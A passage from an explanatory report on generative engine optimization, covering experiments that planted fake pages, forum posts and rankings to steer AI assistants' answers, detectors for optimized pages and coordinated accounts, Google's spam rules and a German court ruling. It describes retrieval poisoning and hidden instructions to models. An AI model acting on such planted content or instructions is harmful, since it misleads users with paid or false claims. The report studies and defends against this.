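After moderators of a Reddit community about supplements reported that marketers were already planting such posts, the team also ran 460 questions about poorly tested supplements through Co-STORM. In 46 reports (10%), the agent mentioned a compound that does not exist.

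These rates apply only if a planted comment survives moderation and appears in the search engine's extract. The researchers also chose subjects that people discuss on forums, and used GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model. Running the attack on commercial agents would have polluted the live web, so they counted those agents' citations instead. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) from OpenAI's version, so forum posts would have been a poor way to reach OpenAI's agent on these questions.

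Ignoring all user-generated content would block the attack. When the team tried this with Co-STORM, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They suspect the score misses much of what forums contribute, such as first-hand experience. Software that looks for unnatural wording did not help, because the planted text was more fluent than genuine comments.

### Tests by journalists and marketers

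In the best-known test of 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google repeated the ranking as fact. Germain describes the test in an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. During the interview, the host searched for the best traffic cops at hula-hooping, a topic Germain had also made up, and Google's AI Overview described two officers who do not exist.

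Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the hot dog title with an article of her own, but the assistant kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, coverage that debunks a planted claim can help keep it in AI answers.

Germain's page succeeded even though it was on a little-visited personal website, while the Fudan team's 40 blog posts failed. It may have helped that he is an established journalist writing under his own name and that nobody else had ranked reporters by hot-dog eating.

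Deana Burke, a marketer, invented a natural deodorant brand, spent $11.25 on a web address and built a three-page site. Three weeks later, according to *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, ChatGPT put the brand first in all four answers to narrow questions about skin irritation from particular ingredients. It did not name the brand in response to any of 13 broader queries, such as those asking for the best deodorant. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it.

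CCTV staged a similar test with commercial GEO software for its consumer-rights show in March. An industry insider used the software to promote the Apollo-9, an invented fitness wristband with "black hole-level battery life". Caixin Global (2026) reports that he generated more than ten fake articles and that two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days. TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes that the broadcast did not name the two chatbots. Others therefore cannot check the result.

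AI assistants may also repeat a detailed false claim over a vague true one. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) spread three false stories about an invented maker of luxury paperweights, and almost every AI tool he tried used some of the false information. He concludes that AI tools use the most detailed story. He works for Ahrefs, whose customers want to manage how AI tools describe them. The invented company also had no real record to contradict the stories.

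### Do self-promotional lists work?

AI assistants do cite self-promotional lists, but how often is unclear. Germain mentions a study he does not name, in which ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of searches for the best product in a category. That figure may be too high for self-promotional lists, since only some of the "best X" lists in Allsopp's count ranked their own publishers first.

A citation may also do little for the publisher, since Google's AI features often cite a self-promotional list but recommend someone else. Two reports describe a similar pattern in ChatGPT. *Some Brands On ChatGPT’s Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions* (Southern, 2026) describes data showing that, on comparison questions, brands ChatGPT rarely named from memory also appeared less often when it searched, even if the cited pages covered them. *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often*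 (Rijo, 2026) reports that brands in ChatGPT's first search query appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands found through retrieval. That analysis included only 27 first queries, and a brand may be in the query because it is already a strong candidate.

The payroll vendor might therefore do better by targeting a narrow question that few pages answer, such as how payroll works for seasonal farm workers in a particular state. It could also hide its role. CUHK Business School describes brands that covertly create articles on the top ten products in a market and give their own products disproportionate space.

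### What the companies changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. In May, Google updated its spam policies to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that, according to Google, the change only clarified rules it already enforced.

The Fudan team reported its findings to all ten companies. Six of the assistants' makers, including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, replied that they would take the findings into account, but the team describes no specific fix. The supplements community on Reddit changed how it moderates posts in response.

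### Which harms are known?

The tests show that working assistants have repeated planted falsehoods as fact. Germain also found examples outside of tests, including product information that came from a company's fake medical study. Android Authority, citing the Guardian, reports that ChatGPT's shopping results included cloned stores, including imitations of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley, and that customers who ordered from them lost money and exposed their payment details. Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* calls this "AI poisoning" and says some of the stores reportedly disappeared from the results after OpenAI learned of them. But neither report shows that the fraudsters used GEO, and ChatGPT may simply have failed to recognize the stores as fake.

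GEO probably leads some people to buy worse products, though this is unproven. For this to happen, a promotional claim has to reach the answer, the reader has to act on it, and the product has to be worse than what they would otherwise have bought. The experiments test only the first step. GEO probably also takes some citations away from independent reviewers, because an answer cites only a few pages and a planted page may take a reviewer's place. None of these studies recorded which sources the planted pages displaced.

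Nobody has measured how many everyday answers contain a claim that someone paid to put there. Estimates of how many retrieved pages look optimized can't tell us, because a page can be optimized without anyone paying for it. The experiments can't tell us either, because they use invented concepts and products, which researchers choose because they are easy to trace and unlikely to hurt anyone. Most companies that pay for GEO sell real products in markets where many other pages compete for the same answer.

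## Can optimized pages be detected, and how common are they?

Software can pick out optimized texts fairly well in tests, where researchers know which texts they optimized. It would do much worse on the live web, because most pages there are probably not optimized, and even a low error rate among those pages would produce many false alarms.

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on both questions in *GEO-Flag*. They built a test set, trained a detector on part of it, and ran the detector on about 10,000 pages from real search results.

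### Building a fair test

A detector needs labeled examples, but often only the publisher knows whether a live web page has undergone GEO. Chu and colleagues therefore made their own examples. They wrote or collected 400 questions, 100 each about health, finance, technology and travel, and found one web page for each question. Every page dated from before October 2022, when neither ChatGPT nor the term GEO existed, so its author is unlikely to have optimized it for AI answers.

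Language models then produced two more versions of each page. For the "AI-polished" version, a model corrected the grammar and phrasing but kept the content. For the "AI-written" version, a model wrote a new article from a summary of the page. Neither prompt mentioned visibility in AI answers. Together with the originals, these versions made 1,200 unoptimized texts.

Another 2,000 texts came from applying eight families of GEO methods to the human-written and AI-written texts. One family combined up to 13 rewriting strategies. Another used AutoGEO's learned rules at light, medium or full strength. In two "stealthy" families, the model was instructed to avoid obvious signs of optimization. For one family, two people edited the texts by hand.

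The test needs the AI-polished and AI-written controls because most GEO tools use a language model to rewrite pages. If humans had written every unoptimized text without AI, a detector could score well just by recognizing AI prose. It would then flag ordinary AI-written pages as optimized.

Several existing detectors had this weakness. Chu and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of optimized texts found):

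F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, had an F1 of 0.876, but its other scores imply that it flagged 81% of the unoptimized AI-written texts and 4% of the unoptimized texts of human origin, including those polished by AI. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had the highest F1 of any existing method, 0.880, and flagged 63% of the first group and 7% of the second.

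An assistant also can't rely on asking a language model whether a page looks optimized. Chu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 a definition of the task but no training examples. Their F1 scores were 0.776 and 0.771, while a program that flagged every text would have scored 0.770. Both models caught almost all the texts that used blunt instructions or boasts to sway an AI system, but of the 54 texts that people had optimized by hand, Gemini caught two (3.7%) and Claude caught four (7.4%).

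### Training on pairs

Chu and colleagues' own detector is based on ModernBERT, a small language model. It scores each text and flags those that score above zero. With ordinary training on one labeled text at a time, its F1 was 0.862.

They improved it by also training it on pairs of texts, a method they call intervention-paired training. During training, the model tries to minimize a total penalty, or loss:

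L = L_cls + α × L₊ + β × L₀

The first term, L_cls, is the usual penalty for labeling individual texts wrongly. The second applies to pairs made up of an original and its optimized version:

L₊ = average of max(0, *m* − [*z*(optimized) − *z*(original)])

This penalty disappears once the optimized version scores at least *m* points higher than the original. The third term applies to pairs made up of an original and its AI-polished version, and penalizes any difference between their scores:

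L₀ = average of |*z*(polished) − *z*(original)|

Chu and colleagues set *m* to 2 and both weights, α and β, to 1. If an original scores −1 and its optimized version scores 0.5, the rise of 1.5 is 0.5 short of *m*, so the pair adds a penalty of 0.5. If the polished version scores −0.4, a rise of 0.6, that pair adds a penalty of 0.6. Both texts in a pair have the same subject and original author, so the model can't use either to tell them apart and has to learn what GEO changes.

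The paired training raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.944 on questions not used in training. False flags on AI-written texts fell from 27.5% to 11.7%, still far above the 0.8% for texts of human origin. With β at 0.5, the gap between the two groups shrank from 10.8 points to 2.5, but the detector missed more optimized texts. That setting might suit an assistant that labels pages publicly, since a false label could harm an honest publisher.

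In a second test, on 281 new pairs of original and optimized texts, the detector identified 89.0% of the optimized texts, and 98.8% of the texts it flagged were optimized. These high scores come from a test without AI-written controls, which are the hardest texts for the detector to classify.

### What the detector found in search results

To estimate how common optimized pages are, Chu and colleagues took the pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real user queries. In late July 2026 they obtained usable text from 10,095 of the 13,985 pages. The detector flagged 898 of these, or 8.90%. The rate was slightly higher for Gemini's sources (9.09%) than for Google's results (8.14%).

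The detector flagged more recently modified pages more often: 2.4% of pages last modified in 2023, 7.0% of those from 2024, 12.8% of those from 2025 and 16.36% of those from 2026. Only a fifth of the pages had a usable modification date, and that date doesn't show whether or when anyone optimized the page.

Rates also varied between websites. The detector flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages and 19 of 434 YouTube pages, but none of the 613 from Wikipedia or the 73 from Healthline. The last two results are weak evidence, because some of the detector's unoptimized training examples came from those sites and it may have learned their style. That concern doesn't apply to the Cleveland Clinic and WebMD, where it flagged none of 184 pages.

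Chu and colleagues also examined the sources that the flagged pages cite. An automated system rated 69.34% of 6,663 citations as hard to verify. Nearly all of these led to sites with little editorial accountability, such as anonymous, promotional or user-generated ones. The rating does not measure whether a claim is true. The researchers rated only the citations on flagged pages, so the figure does not show that optimized pages cite worse sources than other pages. It is also a percentage of citations, not pages, so pages with many citations have a large influence on it, and the 409 of 898 flagged pages with no citations have none.

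### How many of the flags are right?

The detector flagged 8.90% of pages, which may differ from the share that publishers optimized. Chu and colleagues warn that detection errors affect their estimate but do not correct for them. The correction below is this report's own calculation.

It starts from the detector's results on the main test set. Only one set of whole numbers fits the published accuracy, F1 and group scores: the detector flagged 552 of 602 optimized texts (91.7%) and 16 of 360 others (4.4%). If the same rates held on the web, and *p* is the true share of optimized pages, then:

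share flagged = *p* × 91.7% + (1 − *p*) × 4.4%

Setting the share flagged to 8.90% and solving for *p* gives 5.1%. So about 515 of the 10,095 pages would be optimized, and the detector would flag 472 of them, along with 426 of the other 9,580. Only 53% of its flags would be right, compared with 97% on the test set, where most texts were optimized.

The answer depends heavily on how many unoptimized pages are AI-written, because the detector wrongly flagged 14 of the 120 AI-written texts but only 2 of the 240 of human origin:

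| AI-written share of unoptimized pages | False positive rate | Pages truly optimized | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 8.9% | 91% |
| 16% | 2.6% | 7.1% | 73% |
| 24% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 33% (as in the test set) | 4.4% | 5.1% | 53% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 32% |

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through four AI search engines and classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot, with Gemini at 14.7%. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content.

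Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 5.8% for .gov sites. These figures are probably too high to use in the table, because they include human-written pages that a model only edited, which GEO-Flag rarely misclassifies as optimized.

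The rows for 16% and 24% therefore seem the most plausible. If so, about 6–7% of the pages in Chu and colleagues' sample were optimized, and roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the flags were correct.

Even this range is too precise, since it rests on just 16 false flags. Sampling error in that number alone could move the 5.1% calculated for the test-set mix to anywhere between about 2% and 7%. The true share may also be lower because the detector could wrongly flag more pages on the live web, which has many shopping pages whose normal format may look optimized. The unoptimized test texts derived from pages by just 14 publishers, most of them well known. But the true share would be higher if the detector misses more GEO on real pages than it did in the test.

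AI writing could also explain some of the increase among recently modified pages, but probably not all of it. If AI had written every page modified in 2026 and none had been optimized, the detector would have flagged 11.7% of them at its test error rate. It flagged 16.36%, so some of those pages probably were optimized, although the 11.7% comes from only 120 texts.

Visokay and colleagues also show a better way to make this correction. They ran their AI-text detectors on web pages archived before 2022, when almost no pages contained AI-generated text, to estimate how often the detectors were wrong. Nobody was optimizing for AI answers then either, so researchers could run GEO-Flag on similar pages to measure how often it flags ordinary human-written ones. They would still need a separate check for modern AI-written pages.

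The more pages an answer cites, the more likely the detector is to mislabel at least one. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, answers with citations had nine citations on average. If an assistant ran the detector on nine unoptimized pages, it would have about a one-in-three chance of falsely labeling at least one, assuming the test set's false positive rate and independent errors.

### Finding the accounts behind the pages

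Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, looked instead for the people who publish optimized pages. They paid a Chinese GEO vendor for two articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them. Then they searched three large Chinese platforms for other companies that those accounts promoted, found more accounts promoting the same companies, and repeated the process.

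They counted an account as part of the network if it showed at least one of three patterns:

- it promoted several unrelated clients;
- it used the same title as another account for the same client;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

This led them to 3,755 accounts. The 1,985 they analyzed in detail had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Most sold ordinary goods and services. The typical account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers, so these articles had few direct readers.

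In a manual check of 72 accounts, the rule had precision and recall of about 92%. That precision is better than GEO-Flag's likely precision on the web, but it too depends on the base rate. The search had already been limited to accounts that mentioned known clients, and about two-thirds of the active ones on Bilibili met the rule. If the rule were applied to all the accounts on a platform, a much larger share of the matches could be false positives.

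Tang and colleagues also asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for recommendations in nine product and service categories that the network targeted. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the team could retrieve. Adding apparent copies on other sites raised this to 7.2%. Counting every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. These figures can't be compared directly with GEO-Flag's 8.90%, because Tang and colleagues chose questions that the network was trying to influence.

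The network also shows that signs in the text can quickly go out of date. In December 2025, 50% of its articles on Bilibili had a ranking in the title. CCTV exposed the use of ranked lists in March 2026, and by September the share had fallen to 18%. Other formats, such as questions a buyer might ask, became more common. A detector trained to look for "top ten" lists would have missed many of the new articles. Tang and colleagues argue that coordinated posting is a more lasting sign, because promoting a client still takes many accounts.

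### Why text cannot show intent

Chu and colleagues could label their test texts because they had a record of what they did to each one, but no such record exists for the live web. The payroll vendor's list might have been written by a GEO firm, a marketing employee who wanted to rank in Google, or someone who copied a competitor's format. If all three had produced the same words, a detector that reads only the text would give them the same score.

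Chu and colleagues describe an Amazon listing for a $60 phone plan as having strong GEO signals because it repeats the price, data allowance and roaming terms in short, self-contained statements. An assistant can easily extract such statements, but shoppers want the same information, so the listing may have been written for AI systems, for shoppers, or for both. The researchers accept that they cannot establish the intent behind individual pages.

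A website can have a file made specifically for AI systems without its owner intending it. Some websites have an llms.txt file, which gives language models a simplified version of the site's content. Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) found one on about 2.1% of sites. About 40% of these files were linked to a single plugin, All in One SEO, so some owners may not know they have one.

The clearest exception is a hidden instruction to the model. It serves no purpose for human readers, so it is strong evidence that someone was trying to influence the answer. But the website's owner may not be responsible, since an outsider could have put it in a comment or forum post.

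Evidence about accounts has a similar limit. Tang and colleagues write that their data identify "publishing behavior, not intent or responsibility." A company might pay an agency for publicity without knowing that the agency uses dozens of accounts.

Intent matters for more than labels, because Google's spam rules also depend partly on a page's purpose.

### Facts that are easier to check

An assistant can often establish that a source has an interest without guessing why anyone wrote the page. The most useful check is whether the website's owner sells a product that the page recommends. For the payroll list, the assistant would check whether the site's owner makes any of the ten products. If the owner makes the top-ranked one, the assistant can tell the reader so whether or not a GEO firm was involved, and rewording the list would not change the result of the check.

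Such checks seem feasible at scale, since *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* already separated brands' own sites from those of other businesses. An assistant would need a broader database of owners and products, including subsidiaries and brands with different names. The assistant would still make mistakes, but a publisher could point to a specific factual error, which is much easier than proving that it never meant to influence an AI system.

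The check would correctly pass the volunteer's mushroom site, but it would miss articles that companies had paid to place on other people's websites, like the $14 posts in the Fudan experiment. It would also miss review sites that earn commissions, unless the assistant looked for those payments separately.

Some payments leave a trace in a page's code. Google asks publishers to add the tag rel="sponsored" to links that are advertisements or paid placements, and its *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021) also tells site owners to tag affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission. An assistant could read these tags automatically. A tag is good evidence of a commercial link, but the link may be in an advertisement unrelated to the passage the assistant cites. A missing tag proves very little, because publishers who want to hide a payment can leave the tag out.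 The payroll vendor would have no paid link to tag if it linked to its own product.

Copies of an article on other sites can reveal some paid placements that the ownership check misses. Tang and colleagues found 1,394 cases in which an article on Bilibili reappeared under the same title on Baijiahao, a Baidu publishing platform. About half of the copies appeared within an hour. Copying alone doesn't prove payment, since newspapers routinely reprint agency reports. But an assistant should not count copies as independent recommendations, because they may all come from a single source.

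An account's history can help tell these cases apart. An account that praises a skincare brand, a private hospital and a loan app on the same day is more suspicious than a news site that reprints an agency report. But some real news outlets also carry sponsored articles, and Tang and colleagues had to set aside 51 of them after their rule flagged them. Platforms are better placed than assistants to run this check because they can see an account's full history and may know who registered it.

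## What have search engines done about the same problem?

Publishers optimized pages for search engines long before AI assistants existed. Search engines tolerate most of this optimization and rank the worst pages lower, usually without telling users. They label advertisements but not ordinary optimized pages. An assistant could copy that approach, but it suits a list of links better than a written answer.

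### From stuffed keywords to rented reputations

Keyword stuffing is one of the simplest forms of search spam. A publisher fills a page with words people search for, as when a plumber's site lists every city where the plumber wants customers. This can fool a system that ranks pages by matching words, so search engines began to look at links as well. In PageRank, the algorithm behind early Google, a link counts as a vote for the page it leads to, and votes from well-linked pages count for more.

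Publishers then began to buy links, trade them and plant them in forum comments. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) describes link spam as probably the most common forbidden tactic. Other publishers ran content farms, which produce large numbers of cheap pages, each aimed at a slightly different search. Generative AI has made these pages even cheaper to produce.

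Publishers can also buy an expired web address to benefit from the old site's reputation. One of Google's examples is casino content on an address that once belonged to an elementary school. A simpler method is to pay a respected website to host a page.

Each countermeasure made one signal harder to fake, and publishers turned to another. Keyword stuffing probably does little good now, and in the 2023 GEO experiments it made pages less visible in AI answers. But none of these practices has disappeared, and Google's current rules cover them all.

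Search engines never tried to eliminate optimization itself. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results were certainly optimized. If Google had labeled every optimized page, most results would have carried the label, and users would have had little help deciding which ones to trust.

### A year of product searches

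In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) measured how well search engines handled the kind of query that self-promotional lists target. They followed 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from August 2022 to September 2023. For most of that time, they saved the top 20 results about every two weeks from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine whose basic word-matching formula ignores much of what SEO targets.

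Their main sign of a commercial motive was affiliate links. They also sorted the most frequent websites by hand:

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent websites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in a large general web collection had affiliate links, but most pages in that collection have nothing to do with shopping, so ChatNoir is the fairer comparison. ChatNoir searches a smaller collection, though, which may explain part of the gap. An affiliate link doesn't make a review bad. Still, pages near the top of the commercial results had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive wording.

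Google's changes to its ranking system helped. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect, and several spam sites disappeared from the results entirely, but affiliate pages gradually returned between updates. Over the year, affiliate spam in Google's results fell somewhat, while the text of the pages grew more repetitive on all the commercial search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that neither the search engines nor the spammers are gaining a permanent advantage.

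Some publishers adapted by switching from plausible review sites to mass-produced pages of Amazon listings. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the 30 most frequent sites, which suggested to the researchers that adding a low-quality review section to a respectable title could be lucrative. Even the two researchers who sorted the sites had trouble telling the categories apart. They disagreed seven times over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and five times over whether one was a review farm or spam.

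The study ended before AI answers became common in search. Google has continued to update its systems, and *User First Intelligence* (2026) lists two named spam updates in August and September 2026. It also cites trade-press reports that, since September, Google has countered software it suspects of tracking rankings by showing it altered result pages. Ahrefs, which sells such tracking, put the affected share at 5–20%, depending on the provider.

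False feedback could work well against GEO methods like CORE that learn from an engine's rankings. It could also mislead independent researchers who, like Bevendorff and colleagues, collect results automatically.

### What makes a page spam?

Several of Google's central spam rules depend on why a publisher did something:

| Practice | When it is spam | What Google accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Links | The publisher creates them primarily to manipulate rankings | Paid links with a "sponsored" or "nofollow" tag |
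| Mass-produced pages | The primary purpose is to manipulate rankings and not to help users | Pages that add value, including AI-written ones |
| Third-party content on an established site | It is there mainly to exploit the site's existing ranking signals | Advertorials meant for the site's own readers, news agency stories, forums |

The payroll vendor's list would probably break none of these rules. It is a single page on the vendor's own site, and the vendor may not have bought any links to it. Google's policies don't mention sellers that rank themselves first, though Google reserves the right to act against spam that the policies don't name.

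Purpose is hard to prove from a page's text, so Google's reviewers look for outward signs. For third-party content, they consider how much control the host site has over the page, whether the page's design and quality match the rest of the site, whether it names an author, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single sign is necessary or sufficient.

Google says, for example, that it would probably act against an article in a business publication that sends readers to a marketplace for CBD oils, if the article has no named author or commercial disclaimer, duplicates the marketplace's text and can't be reached from the publication's menus. It probably wouldn't act against a freelancer's interviews with celebrity chefs on a news site, even with affiliate links to cookware, if the site clearly marks the links and takes editorial responsibility. An assistant that reads only the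 extract it retrieved could not check most of these details.

A site that breaks Google's rules may rank lower or be removed from the results. When a human reviewer imposes such a penalty, called a manual action, Google notifies the site's owner, who can ask for reconsideration. Google does not tell searchers about the penalty.

### A tag that readers don't see

Google accepts buying and selling links as a normal part of web advertising, provided the publisher tags them "sponsored" or "nofollow" so that they don't pass on ranking credit. A newspaper can therefore publish a paid article that links to a payroll vendor without the link improving the vendor's position in search results.

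The tag is a disclosure to a machine and doesn't appear on the screen, so readers of the article depend on whatever notice the newspaper prints. Separate disclosures work reasonably well for a search engine, because readers need to know who paid for the text and Google needs to know which links to ignore.

Google's tag for paid links works less well for AI answers. The tag removes the credit that the link would have passed on, but the paid article stays in the index, and an assistant can repeat its praise for the vendor without counting the link. Google has no equivalent tag for a paid paragraph, so a publisher can follow the link rules and still supply an assistant with advertising copy.

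### How Google's rules changed for AI answers

In March 2025, Google defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly." In *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Schwartz compares the wording just before and after Google updated the definition in May 2026. Before the update, it already referred to techniques instead of content. The update replaced ranking highly with "featuring content prominently" and added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search."

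The old wording fitted AI answers poorly because a hidden instruction can make a model recommend a particular brand without changing the page's rank. Under the new wording, such an instruction is spam. A page whose claims are all true is also spam if its publisher used forbidden techniques to get it into the answer, because either deceiving users or manipulating the system is enough to meet the definition.

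But Google's list of spam practices still has no separate entry for AI answers, so publishers have to work out which GEO practices count as manipulation. The definition also applies only to Google Search and doesn't bind the companies behind ChatGPT or Claude.

In its guide to its AI features, published the same month, Google encourages first-hand reviews and original material, which publishers may create partly because they want AI systems to cite them. It treats several popular GEO tactics as harmless but unnecessary, including llms.txt files, special markup and splitting an article into small chunks for a model. However, publishers break Google's spam rule on mass-produced content if they guess the related searches a model will generate and create a separate page for each one, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

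The guide is oddly mild about fake recommendations. It says seeking "inauthentic 'mentions'" on blogs and forums isn't as helpful as it might seem, because Google's ranking systems favor good content and other systems block spam. That seems too optimistic, at least for obscure subjects, since Google's AI search cited planted articles in the Fudan experiment.

### The European exception

Google's rule on third-party content caused a long dispute with European regulators. Google introduced the rule in March 2024 and widened it that November, according to The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* describes a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content. Users then think they are dealing with the respected site, and ranking systems treat the content as the site's own.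 Google argues that allowing this would let companies pay for better rankings and displace sites that compete on the quality of their own content.

Some publishers saw the rule as an attack on a normal source of income. Profit's *German media group accuses Google of unfair search ranking penalties* (2025) reports that ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to EU antitrust regulators in April 2025 that Google was penalizing legitimate websites. That November, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms. The act requires Google to give publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025).

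The European Commission's monitoring indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners. The Commission said Google's anti-spam policy affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites" (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*, 2025). Google replied that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable.

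Both sides could be right about different pages. A newspaper's discount-code section may be useful to readers and clearly marked as commercial, while a payday lender's article on the same site may be there only to rank well in search results. Both pages can be published under the same kind of contract.

Google backed down on manual penalties for third-party content in August 2026, when it could have faced a fine of up to 10% of its global turnover. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), these penalties have not affected results shown to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) since August 30. Google may instead treat the affected section as separate from the rest of the site.

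Google normally presumes that a page, even a new one, is about as good as the other pages on its site. When Google separates a section from the rest of the site, it drops that presumption, and its systems gradually learn to rank the section independently. Casino pages on a medical site would then compete with other casino pages on their own merits. Separation isn't automatic, and Google doesn't use it as a ranking signal.

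Suppose the payroll vendor pays a business newspaper to host its list, mainly so that the list benefits from the newspaper's reputation in search rankings. Google could lower the list's ranking or remove it from results for a user in Chicago. For a user in Paris, the list could still rank on its own merits as a page about payroll software, but it might gradually lose the boost from the newspaper's reputation.

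A Commission spokesman welcomed Google's change to its spam policy in the EU as "the repeal of this policy", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. That overstates the change, since the penalties continue elsewhere and a section that Google ranks separately in Europe may still lose traffic. Google had already argued in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) that ranking a section independently is not a demotion, but that distinction may matter little to a publisher that loses visitors.

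Google also softened its criteria worldwide. In March 2025, its examples of abuse included outside suppliers' coupons published on a news site mainly because of the site's reputation, and new sections that relied mainly on freelancers in order to rank well. Google now gives a well-integrated coupon section and a freelancer's interviews with chefs as examples of content it probably wouldn't act against.

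The dispute matters for assistants because a rule against manipulation can also take income from legitimate publishers. The DMA's duties apply to Google Search because the Commission designated it in 2023, so they don't automatically extend to every assistant. But any company that discounts sources on a large scale can expect similar complaints. It could use separation as a milder option, judging a paid article without counting the host's reputation.

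### Google's short-lived warnings

For a while, Google warned users about poor results. Robertson, Williams and colleagues collected results for 1.4 million queries shared on social media (*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, 2025). In October 2023, 301 of these queries (0.02%) produced a banner warning that the results might not be reliable. Fewer did in March 2024, and none did that September, although the average quality of the results had hardly changed. Google seems to have dropped the banner in August 2024.

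While the banner existed, Google used it sparingly and inconsistently. When the researchers repeated the searches about every four hours, an average of 3.2% of the queries with a banner had lost it by the next round. They also trained a model to predict where the banner would appear. It flagged 29 to 58 times as many result pages for low quality as Google had.

The banner applied to the whole page of results rather than to a particular website. It never appeared when a user restricted a search to particular sites, even sites with the lowest possible quality score. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the banner's noncommittal wording may explain this, because a warning above results from a single site would clearly refer to that site's publisher. A label on an assistant's citation would also clearly refer to one publisher.

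Search engines label advertisements much more consistently, as regulators have told them to. But an "ad" label shows only that someone paid the search engine, so users can't infer from its absence on the payroll vendor's list who wrote the list or why.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of the search engines' work carries over to AI answers automatically. A page that Google removes for spam can't easily reach Google's AI features, because they rely on the same ranking systems. In Chen and Koudas's study, most pages that ChatGPT's search returned were missing from Google's top results, so ChatGPT benefits less, if at all.

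Demotion also has a harsher effect in an assistant. Readers can still find a demoted source by scrolling down a results page, but an assistant cites only a few of the pages it retrieves, so a source that drops from first to fifteenth will usually disappear from the answer. A wrongly demoted publisher therefore loses more than it would in ordinary search.

Search engines also have little need to describe their sources because users visit the pages and can see the notice on a sponsored article. Google's rules partly depend on this, since they count a clear commercial disclaimer in a page's favor. Tang and colleagues point out that search spam needs a human visitor, while GEO "needs no reader at all." When an assistant reads the page, the user sees the publisher's notice only if the assistant passes it on.

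The user instead reads the assistant's own wording, and a German court has treated this difference as legally relevant. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law normally holds a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court refused Google that protection because an AI Overview is a new text, not a list of results.

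The court also rejected the argument that users can check the sources themselves. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google repeated this argument afterwards, saying that "people can dig deeper and verify". In the judges' view, an overview that reads as a complete answer gives users no visible warning that it may be unreliable. They added that the web would remain usable without AI Overviews, so the reason for sparing search engines from broad monitoring duties did not apply to them.

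The ruling is preliminary, and Germany's highest civil court has yet to decide a related case. The ruling also concerned accusations that appeared on none of the cited pages. Because a planted claim does appear on a cited page, the company behind the assistant could still argue that the falsehood was someone else's.

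## Does advertising law already require a disclosure, and from whom?

US and EU law already require many publishers to disclose a commercial interest, and regulators in both places expect search services to label results they were paid to rank higher. Neither US nor EU law seems to require anyone to disclose generative engine optimization (GEO) itself. The main gap arises when an assistant cites a source that has a commercial interest, without being paid to cite it. The duty to disclose then usually falls on the publisher, but people who read the assistant's answer may never see the publisher's notice.

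### The US test for deception

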